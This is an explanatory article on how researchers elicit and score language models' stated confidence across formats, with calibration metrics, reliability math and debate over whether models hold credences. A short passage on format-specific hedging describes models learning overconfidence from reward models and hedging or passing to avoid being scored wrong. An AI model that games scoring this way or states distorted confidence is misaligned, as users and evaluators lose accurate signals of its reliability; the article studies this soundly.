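# Does a language model's stated confidence stay the same when the question format changes?

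## Five ways of asking a model how sure it is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one of them to the text and repeats. When the text ends in a factual question, the model usually continues with an answer, which is usually fluent whether it is right or wrong. Users and researchers therefore also look for *expressed confidence*, which is anything in the model's output that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. They can ask for it in several ways, called *elicitation formats*, and each yields a different kind of output.

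The table uses the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", an example from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The right answer is Thomas Jefferson. The outputs are invented but typical of what each format produces.

| Format | The model's task | Possible output | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Answer in a sentence, or add a label from a fixed list | "I think it was Thomas Jefferson", or "Thomas Jefferson: likely" | The hedge or the label |
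| Percentage | Answer and add a number | "Thomas Jefferson, 85%" | 0.85 |
| Multiple choice | Pick one of several lettered names | "(B)" | The letter and its probability |
| Yes/no | Judge the proposed answer "Thomas Jefferson" | "True" | The verdict and its probability |
| Ranking | Pick which of two questions it more likely got right | "The one about the president" | The winner of the pair |

### What each format involves

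Confidence expressed in words must be converted to numbers before it can be compared with other measures. A *verbal qualifier*, or hedge, is a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think" that signals a degree of doubt. The conversion can be mechanical when the labels come from a fixed list. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven labels evenly from "very low" (0) to "very high" (1), so "high" counts as 0.83 only because it is sixth on the list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

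Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two other ways of converting words to numbers. One took its numbers from a survey of 123 people. The other used how often answers with a given label were right on a separate set of questions: if 70% of the "likely" answers were right, "likely" became 0.70. This is a sensible way to predict errors, but the number comes from the answer key rather than the word. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects a conversion of this kind as circular and uses a fixed one. People don't agree on a universal conversion either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews half a century of research in which people attached widely varying numbers to the same expression, though five common expressions (from "very unlikely" to "very likely") overlapped enough to serve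 as standard scales.

Free sentences are even harder to score. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to score how certain each one sounded. Its instructions included examples: an answer opening with "I think" scored 0.8, one opening with "I'm not really sure about this" scored 0.6, and an admission of not knowing scored 0.

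A *numeric confidence* is the number given in the percentage format. It needs no dictionary, but researchers ask for it in different ways. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked for the answer and percentage together and recorded a reply such as "D, 90%" as a confidence of 0.9. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after the answer, using a prompt that defines some points on the scale (70 means "moderately confident"). Tian and colleagues tried both timings, and the two sometimes gave very different calibration.

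A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so the model's confidence is measured by the *option probability*, the probability that its output layer gives to the option it chose. For example, it might give 0.85 to (B), its choice, 0.10 to (A) and 0.05 to (C). Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the lettered options first. Otherwise the probability of one answer is split among different phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The option probability also depends on the other options. In their example about the first president, the other choices are Barack Obama and Michael Jackson, and a high probability for Washington against those two does not necessarily mean that the model would name him without seeing the options.

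In the yes/no format, the model judges one proposed answer without seeing alternatives. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer and had it complete the line with (A) for true or (B) for false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" or "yes". Where a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) by repeating the request and counting how often the model chose "true". In the similar *answer-or-pass decision*, the model either answers or declines, sometimes under stated rewards and penalties. A pass shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. Rewards can set that threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and a pass earns zero, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

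Rankings work differently, because no single output expresses how sure the model is of any one answer. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, paired each question with other questions chosen at random, showed the model both questions with its own answers, and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. The choices are noisy and sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the researchers treated them like the results of a chess season and fitted a rating to each question. In the Bradley–Terry model, one of the rating systems they used, question *i* with rating $s_i$ beats question *j* with probability

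$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

A question rated 3 should therefore beat one rated 1 in three comparisons out of four. The ratings produce a *confidence ranking* of the questions, but a rating of 3 doesn't give the probability that the answer is right.

### What the model writes and what researchers compute

Hedges, percentages, letters, verdicts and choices between questions are text that a user could read. Researchers read option probability and P(True) off the output layer or estimate them by repetition, and someone chatting with the model normally doesn't see them. The same goes for the probability of a free-form answer, which Tao and colleagues computed as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

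Other measures need only repeated answers. *Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers to one question that match. Xiong and colleagues took an original answer, sampled more answers with some randomness, and counted how many matched the original. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate a related method with five sampled answers to the question about the third president: Jefferson twice, and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. If the original answer was Jefferson, agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

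Counting matches is easy with names and awkward with sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers that imply each other and then measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. This is *semantic entropy*:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of all answers with meaning *c*. Their example is the capital of France. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. With the two Paris answers merged into one meaning of probability 0.9, the entropy drops to 0.33. Zero would mean that every answer had the same meaning.

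Low semantic entropy does not mean that an answer is right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), who computed the measure from ten sampled answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that it misses mistakes a model makes consistently, such as errors learned from its training data. Sampling agreement misses these mistakes too.

If a model writes "60%" but gives the same answer in all ten samples, it contradicts itself less clearly than if it had written "60%" and then "95%", because the percentage is a claim about one answer and the agreement is a fact about how the model generates answers. People often assume, fairly reasonably, that the agreement also reflects the model's confidence.

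### Scoring confidence

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model attaches 70% to ten answers and seven are right, it is calibrated on those ten. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

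$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin *m*. A lower ECE means better calibration. Say a model gives 90% to five answers and 60% to another five, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

ECE values from different papers are not always comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used bins of equal width and scored the confidence in all four options of each question. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin and scored only the most likely option. Tian and colleagues squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

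ECE also has a well-known flaw. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has a perfect ECE of 0, although its confidence is useless for finding the errors. The *Brier score* partly fixes this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The model that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

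*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The standard score is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Let two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. Of the four possible pairs, only 0.6 against 0.7 comes out the wrong way round, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Halving every number would leave the score unchanged and could ruin the calibration. (Some papers also report a plain "AUC". In Tian and colleagues and in Shrivastava and colleagues this is a different quantity, the average accuracy as the model skips more and more of its least confident answers.)

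Both ECE and AUROC compare confidence with the truth. To compare two formats with each other, researchers use a *rank correlation*, which runs from -1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). For *n* questions without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a question's two ranks. If percentages rank four questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and labels rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, every difference is 1 and $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Kendall's version, which counts pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, gives the same data only 0.33, so it matters which one a paper reports.

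Good scores against the truth do not guarantee agreement between formats. Here is an invented case with eight questions:

| Question | Answer | Confidence in format A | Confidence in format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | right | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | right | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | wrong | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | wrong | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | wrong | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | wrong | 25% | 25% |

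In both formats, three of the four answers given with 75% confidence are right, as is one of the four given with 25% confidence. Both formats therefore have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.75. Yet the rank correlation between the two sets of confidences is 0, so knowing the model's confidence on a question in format A gives no information about its confidence on that question in format B.

Two estimators can also have similar calibration but differ in usefulness. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. An estimator that gave each question's true chance of a right answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Another that always gave 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Similar ECEs are therefore weak evidence that two formats agree, and testing for agreement requires comparing them question by question.

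### Base models, tuned models and trained artifacts

The same measure can behave differently in two versions of one model. Developers train a *base model* only to predict text. They get an *instruction-tuned model* by training it further to follow instructions, first on example replies and often afterwards on human preferences. In that later step, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted reward. As Tian and colleagues note, this encourages the model to pile probability onto the preferred answer, where text prediction encourages it to match how often each answer occurs. Whether tuning harms confidence in practice is disputed: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found worse calibration after tuning in all six models they tested, while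 Tao and colleagues found better calibration after it in the Qwen3 family. (The six models included two from Qwen3, so the choice of model family alone cannot explain the conflict.)

One question is how far the formats disagree about the same answers, since honest reports of a single state of uncertainty should largely agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for a stable signal before its experiment, and every pair of formats fell well short. The other question is how to interpret *format-specific hedging*, doubt that a model expresses about an answer in some formats but not in others.

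One possible explanation is a *trained artifact*, an expression of doubt or certainty that training tied to a format and that does not depend on how likely the answer is to be right. For example, a model might open every answer about history with "I believe" because raters liked the modesty, but drop the phrase in multiple choice. Misplaced certainty would also count. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues (2025) in which reward models gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were correct, which trained the language model to be overconfident.

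But training can also teach a model accurate doubt. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from a model for each of many trivia questions and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the chance that it would answer correctly. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was in effect two thirds. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On an unfamiliar story-completion test, the same predictor gave low scores to almost all questions and its AUROC was only 0.61, so its doubt there was much closer to an artifact of training.

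If a model hedges or passes in only one format, that response may still reflect its confidence more accurately than the percentage it states, because it may give the same percentage for many questions. Shrivastava and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples across 12 datasets.

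## What honest uncertainty predicts across formats

Suppose a quiz contestant has answered five questions. For each answer she has a *degree of belief*, or *credence*, that it is right: 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The last answer can still be her best guess if every alternative seems less likely. The host then asks in several formats how sure she is, and she replies honestly each time. One format is an answer-or-pass round, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass scores zero.

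| Degree of belief | Percentage | Label | "Is it probably right?" | Answer or pass | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | Almost certain | Yes | Answer | 1 |
| 0.85 | 85% | Likely | Yes | Answer | 2 |
| 0.70 | 70% | Likely | Yes | Answer | 3 |
| 0.55 | 55% | About even | Yes | Pass | 4 |
| 0.30 | 30% | Unlikely | No | Pass | 5 |

All the columns come from the same five numbers. They look different because each format has its own *reporting rule*, which turns a degree of belief into a word, a number or a choice. For example, she says "likely" for beliefs from 0.6 to 0.9 and "yes" for any belief above 0.5. In philosophy, the *Lockean thesis* is the idea that a yes/no belief is a degree of belief above some threshold. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models.

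### Why the order should stay the same

The cut-off in the answer-or-pass round follows from the payoffs. With a degree of belief $b$, answering earns one point with probability $b$ and loses two with probability $1-b$. The expected score is

$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times (-2) = 3b - 2.$$

She scores zero if she passes, so answering is better only when $3b - 2 > 0$, which means $b > 2/3$. Her expected scores for answering the five questions are 0.85, 0.55, 0.10, -0.35 and -1.10, so she passes on the last two.

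If a wrong answer loses $c$ points instead of two, the cut-off is $c/(1+c)$. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) state the same rule for a bet that gains $r$ points or loses one. Their cut-off is $1/(r+1)$, so $r = 1/2$ gives 2/3 again. To make $t$ the cut-off, a test designer needs a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state such a cut-off in their instructions. It suggests 0.5 with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 2 and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. The first and last fit the formula, but the penalty for 0.75 should be 3. A penalty of 2 gives the contestant's cut-off of 2/3.

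Under every rule in the table, a higher degree of belief never produces a less confident report. In symbols, if $b_i > b_j$, then $f(b_i) \geq f(b_j)$ for every reporting rule $f$. So if one format puts question *i* strictly above question *j*, then $b_i$ must be larger than $b_j$, and every other format has to put *i* above *j* or tie them. The *invariance argument* is that honest reports of one degree of belief per question give the same order of questions in every format, apart from ties and noise.

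By this argument, some pairs of replies that sound inconsistent are compatible. If the contestant's belief in her fourth answer is 0.55, she is correct both to say that it is probably right and to decline to give it. But she would be inconsistent if she called the fourth answer "likely" and the third "about even" while rating the fourth at 55% and the third at 70%.

Honest uncertainty also doesn't predict the exact confidence level behind each response in most formats. Someone who starts saying "likely" at 0.8 is as honest as someone who starts at 0.6. Levels have to match only where the format sets the scale, as percentages and stated payoffs do. A contestant who says 90% and then passes contradicts herself, unless she dislikes risk or doesn't care about the points. Without stated payoffs, a pass is much harder to interpret. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*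 estimates that Gemma 27B, a Google model, switched from mostly passing to mostly answering at a confidence of about 38.6% when its instructions gave no threshold. A contestant with that cut-off would have answered the fourth question.

Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy. As Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. If the contestant is overconfident about history, she will be overconfident in every format, and her answers will still be consistent with each other.

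### How much disagreement noise allows

If the host asks for a percentage twice, the contestant may say 70% and then 65%. A language model's reports can vary too, because most models choose tokens partly at random. The *reliability* of a format is the share of the variation in its reports that comes from stable differences between questions. We can estimate it by asking the same questions in two independent rounds and correlating the reports.

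Let the reports in formats A and B each be a stable part plus an error, $A = T_A + e_A$ and $B = T_B + e_B$, with errors unrelated to each other and to the stable parts. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of A and B, but they do make both sets of reports more spread out. Writing $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the reliabilities, the standard deviation of $T_A$ is $\sqrt{R_A}$ times that of A, and likewise for B. It follows that

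$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

If two formats measure exactly the same beliefs with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, their observed correlation is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$, just above the minimum of 0.60 that *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* set for a stable signal. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

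The formula is more useful in reverse, to estimate the true correlation between formats from the observed one. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and both formats have a reliability of 0.9, the formula gives a true correlation of 0.33, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement. If both reliabilities are 0.35, it gives 0.86. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured each format's reliability.

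Two practical problems can spoil the correction. If both requests come in one conversation, the second reply can copy the first, and the errors are no longer independent. Yamin and colleagues avoided this by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate contexts. The other problem is that with randomness switched off, the model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, which makes a format look perfectly reliable even if a trivial rewording would change the reply. Repeated requests should therefore also vary the wording.

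A model's stated confidence can also vary because its reasoning varies. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So when a model reasons separately before giving a percentage and before choosing a bet, it may reach somewhat different conclusions and report each one honestly.

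### How much disagreement coarse scales allow

A yes/no format can't reproduce a fine ordering even without noise. Suppose one format ranks a large number of questions without ties and another says "yes" to the top share $t$ of them. Scale the ranks to run evenly from 0 to 1, and call the rank $U$. Let $Y$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The ranks have variance 1/12 and the yes/no answers have variance $t(1-t)$. Their covariance is

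$$\int_{1-t}^{1} u\,du - \frac{t}{2} = \frac{t(1-t)}{2}.$$

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest possible rank correlation:

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{t(1-t)/2}{\sqrt{1/12}\,\sqrt{t(1-t)}} = \sqrt{3t(1-t)}.$$

This maximum correlation is 0.87 when half of the replies are "yes" and 0.52 when 10% or 90% are. So a model that skips 10% of questions could skip exactly the ones with the lowest percentages and still show a correlation of only 0.52.

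Answers to two yes/no formats with different cut-offs can have an even lower correlation. In the table, the contestant says "probably right" four times and answers three times, and the correlation between those two columns is 0.61. If a perfectly honest contestant faces many questions and says "yes" to half of them in one format and a tenth in a stricter one, the correlation is 0.33.

Scales with more steps lower the ceiling much less. If the shares of questions tied at each value are $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, the same calculation gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{1 - \sum t_k^3}$. Seven labels used equally often have a ceiling of 0.99. Even a model that says 90% for half of the questions and spreads the others out has a ceiling of 0.94. The ceiling falls to around 0.5 only when the answers are extremely bunched, so coarse labels can't easily explain a correlation of 0.3 between percentages and labels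 when the model uses most of the labels.

One way around the problem is to measure how often a question the model answered has a higher stated percentage than one it passed on. This is AUROC with "answered or passed" in place of "right or wrong". It equals 1 for any model that reports its confidence honestly and without noise, as long as no two questions get the same percentage, wherever the cut-off for answering lies.

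### When the formats ask about different things

The invariance argument also requires every format to measure the same degree of belief. Multiple choice often fails this requirement, because the list of options is evidence about the answer. Suppose the contestant's fourth question is "Who was the third US president?", and she gives 0.55 to Jefferson, 0.25 to Madison and 0.20 to Adams. The host then offers Jefferson, Adams, Barack Obama and Michael Jackson. If she trusts that the right answer is on the list, she can rule out Madison, and her belief in Jefferson should rise to $0.55/0.75 = 0.73$.

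She would now answer a question she had passed on. The ranking of her questions by confidence can also change. If the options for her third question exclude none of the answers she had considered, her belief there stays at 0.70, and her belief on the fourth question rises above it. An experimenter who saw only the percentages and the option probabilities would find a reversal, even though she had reported her beliefs accurately in both formats.

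A stated percentage can also refer to a different answer from the one the researcher scores. For example, a model might write "Jefferson, 60%" in one reply, while the researcher measures the probability of "Adams" from another. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) therefore require the stated percentage, the token probability and the mark for correctness to refer to the same answer. When they kept the prompt the same but scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the measured token probability fell by 0.458 on average.

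Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. They changed only the text before each answer, keeping the answer, its stated percentage and its correctness mark fixed. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of context altered the ranking of the answers as well as raising their probabilities.

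Most of the shift came from the instruction, including a plain request for a short guess. A bare question probably leaves room for a full sentence, so a one-word reply gets a low probability partly because of its style. In that case, the token probability measures how likely the model is to write those words at that point, not how likely the answer is to be right.

Sampling agreement can also differ from stated confidence, even when the contestant is honest. If she is 70% sure the answer is Jefferson and the host keeps asking for her best answer, she will say "Jefferson" every time. Her answers agree 100% of the time, but her stated confidence is still 70%. The two numbers match only if she picks each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it.

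### Five explanations of format-specific hedging

Suppose a model writes "I think it was Jefferson" when it answers freely but states 90% confidence when asked for a number. It also hedges many of its other answers with "I think" and leaves the rest unhedged, but it states 90% for all of them. At least five explanations could fit this pattern.

The least interesting explanation for a mismatch between formats is noise or a coarse scale. The model may hedge in some samples and not in others, or its percentages may bunch at 90% because it rarely uses any other number between 80% and 95%. The formats may also concern different quantities, for instance if the percentage is about an answer the model reached only after writing out its reasoning.

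Conversational convention is more subtle. People say "I think" to be polite, to soften a disagreement or to mark an opinion, as well as to express doubt. They also leave it out where it would sound odd, as in a multiple-choice test. A model that learned from human text could follow the same habits, and then its hedges would depend on the topic and the audience as well as on its degree of belief. (People's confidence, too, changes with the form of the question.)

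Training on one format could produce the same pattern without any such convention, for instance if raters like modest-sounding sentences and never see a percentage. Fine-tuning may also lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, a possibility Yamin and colleagues mention.

The last explanation is that the model avoids answers that could be marked wrong. A vague or hedged sentence is harder to mark as an error, and passing avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test with no penalty, a guess can only gain points, so the contestant would answer all five of her questions. Training on such tests could therefore teach a model to stop expressing doubt in multiple-choice answers while still expressing it in other formats. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends that tests state their confidence targets, partly to reduce the penalty for expressing uncertainty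 appropriately.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Noise or a coarse scale | Averaging repeated reports brings the formats together, and the remaining conflicts lie near cut-offs or within ties |
| Different quantities | The conflict shrinks when every format concerns the same answer, with the same options and the same reasoning |
| Conversational convention | Hedges change with topic and audience even when accuracy stays the same, and base models hedge in the same places |
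| Training on one format | The gap between formats grows from base model to tuned model, and retraining one format mainly changes that format |
| Avoidance of being scored wrong | Hedges and passes increase with the penalty for errors, while the stated percentage stays the same |

These predictions partly overlap. A base model already imitates people who avoid being wrong, and later training can strengthen that convention. An honest reporter would also pass more often under a higher penalty. More passing suggests avoidance only if the model passes more than the percentages and payoffs justify, or if it hedges in ways the percentages do not support.

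A difference between base and tuned models doesn't settle the matter either. Training might have added false doubt to the sentences, taught the model to express doubt that was already there, or removed true doubt from the percentages. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which answers were right.

Suppose a model with well-calibrated degrees of belief gives five answers like the contestant's. It hedges on the last two, leaves the other three unhedged, and says 90% for all five. Over many such questions, about 43% of the hedged answers will be right, compared with 83% of the unhedged ones. Since only the hedges separate strong answers from weak ones, the percentage is more likely to be an artifact of training, even though the hedge first looks out of place. If hedged and unhedged answers were right equally often and the percentages separated strong answers from weak ones well, the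 hedge would be the more likely artifact.

### Does a model have a degree of belief to report?

These predictions assume that the model has one degree of belief about each answer. If it has none, different formats may produce different text, with no underlying belief to misreport.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to models usually mean literally that models have internal states that help cause what they write. They consider it plausible but unproven that such states exist. Credences might explain why models can reason about space, for example, but so might statistical patterns in language. Other researchers have built *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, that tell true sentences from false ones better than chance. Keeling and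 Street reply that the information about truth that probes detect need not be a belief, and that even if it resembles one, it need not come in degrees.

They also doubt that the usual methods would measure credences even if models had them. A single stated percentage comes from a random draw. The spread of repeated answers depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draws are, and on any limit on which tokens can be drawn. They accept that standard settings could remove this distortion but see no positive reason to expect answer frequencies to match credences.

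One objection to token probabilities is that a probability belongs to a token such as "Yes", whereas a credence belongs to a proposition. Researchers can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure" and compare the total with the total for denials. But the model also gives some probability to "probably" and "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine 70% for "Yes" with 12% for "probably". The probabilities also differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", even though the two questions mean the same thing.

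Most of these objections are to reading a credence directly off an output, which the invariance argument doesn't require. The probability of "Yes" only has to rise with the credence, not equal it, and the reliability correction can deal with random draws. The objection about rewording is more serious, because the argument assumes what *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls *extensionality*, that probabilities attach to events and not to descriptions of them. If a new phrasing changes how the questions rank as well as the level of the numbers, researchers have no obvious way to tell which ranking is the model's own.

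Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply first to critics who say that a program trained to predict text can't have beliefs. They think this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still came to track the truth in many areas because it helped them reproduce. A model might also track the truth because it helps the model predict text.

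They then propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right on topics where the model should know the answers.
- *Coherence*: the state roughly obeys logic and probability, and it doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
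- *Use*: the model's output depends on the state in the way that behaviour depends on belief.

On this account, disagreement between formats is evidence about whether a model has beliefs. Strong disagreement might mean that some reports are distorted, or that nothing sufficiently belief-like lies behind them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for the second possibility, and say that it then wouldn't be very useful to talk of a model's beliefs.

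Some researchers prefer to look inside the model because the standard methods for measuring people's confidence depend on incentives. Researchers can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may have no use for it. Internal methods can fail too. Probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

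A third approach leaves the internal state open and asks whether one number per case predicts what the model does. Smolin and Wilder tested this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a party game called Werewolf in which players look for a hidden enemy, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, which included a probability, a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and choices under stated thresholds, costs or bets. They then inferred a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 for each case and required every output to rise with it. For a yes/no decision *j*, the rule was

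$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The ratio $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$ sets the cut-off, and a larger $\beta_j$ makes the decision less random. A contestant with a cut-off of 2/3 and $\beta_j = 5$ has a 68% chance of answering at a belief of 0.70 and an 8% chance at 0.55. If a reporter is honest, noise should therefore cause errors mostly near the cut-off and almost none at a belief of 0.95.

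Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. This worked well for the most capable models, with predictions that ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number per case barely improved the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

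Weaker models did much worse, and their cut-offs also changed with the framing. Three descriptions of the same payoffs should give the same probability cut-off, but these models' cut-offs were often higher when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest model's cut-offs differed little across the descriptions.

This is the best evidence that one degree of belief can underlie answers in several formats. But it concerns events in the world, not the model's confidence in its own answers, and the 16 outputs did not include hedges in free sentences. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Keeling and Street would need evidence that $z$ corresponds to something inside the model that causes its replies.

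Yamin and colleagues set a stricter standard for the stated probability. It should contain all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decisions, and those decisions should move in a consistent direction as it rises. The second condition is needed because a model that states random numbers and decides at random would meet the first. In medical diagnosis tasks, the models' decisions reflected some information about the outcome that their stated probabilities left out, though this gap was small for the strongest models.

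Less favourable evidence comes from stock returns. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting any inconsistencies. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two events that could not both happen, but gave 0.8167 to the event that one or the other would, instead of their sum, 0.7833. A bettor could win about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the outcome. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase guaranteed winnings tenfold.

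Andrews and Sarkar's results show that details irrelevant to a question can change the probability a model reports. A difference between two formats may therefore come from such details and not from the formats themselves. The results don't show that the models lack beliefs, because Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

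Agreement between formats is ambiguous too, because a model would be perfectly consistent if it gave every answer 90%, rated them all "very likely" and never passed. (Its rank correlations would be undefined because all its answers would be tied.) In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that always gave the same number scored a perfect 1.00 for *stability* (giving equal confidence to answers with the same meaning) but 0.00 for *sensitivity* (giving different confidence to answers with different meanings). Comparing formats would never expose such a model, but comparing incompatible answers would. For example, the model might give 90% to Jefferson as the third president and then 90% to Adams, a total of 180% for two answers that can't both be right.

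## How people's confidence changes with the form of the question

People also report different levels of confidence when the question format changes, even in experiments where they have no evident motive to mislead anyone. Most of these experiments use general-knowledge questions, so psychologists can check the reported confidence against the right answers.

### Choices, probabilities and intervals

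Suppose an experimenter asks someone about the population of Burma. In the *half-range* format, the person chooses between "above 10 million" and "below 10 million" and says how sure he is, from 50% to 100%. In the *full-range* format, he gives a probability from 0% to 100% that the population is above 10 million. In *interval production*, he gives the narrowest range that he is, say, 90% sure contains the true figure. All three answers should come from the same beliefs.

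Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson compared probabilities with intervals in 1999 and found that people's calibration depended heavily on the format, an effect known as *format dependence*. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) describes the pattern in this and later work. Overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, is close to zero in the half-range format, slightly higher in the full-range format and extreme in interval production. When people give ranges they claim to be 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside.

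Random error in people's stated confidence can produce part of any measured overconfidence. The answers given with the highest confidence will include many whose confidence was raised by the error, so they will be right less often than stated. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to separate this effect from real bias. They still found little general overconfidence in two-choice questions and pronounced overconfidence when people gave intervals. Overconfidence also varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty, and some people were consistently more overconfident than others. In their review of research on overconfidence, Moore and Healy cite this work among the evidence that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half of the time.

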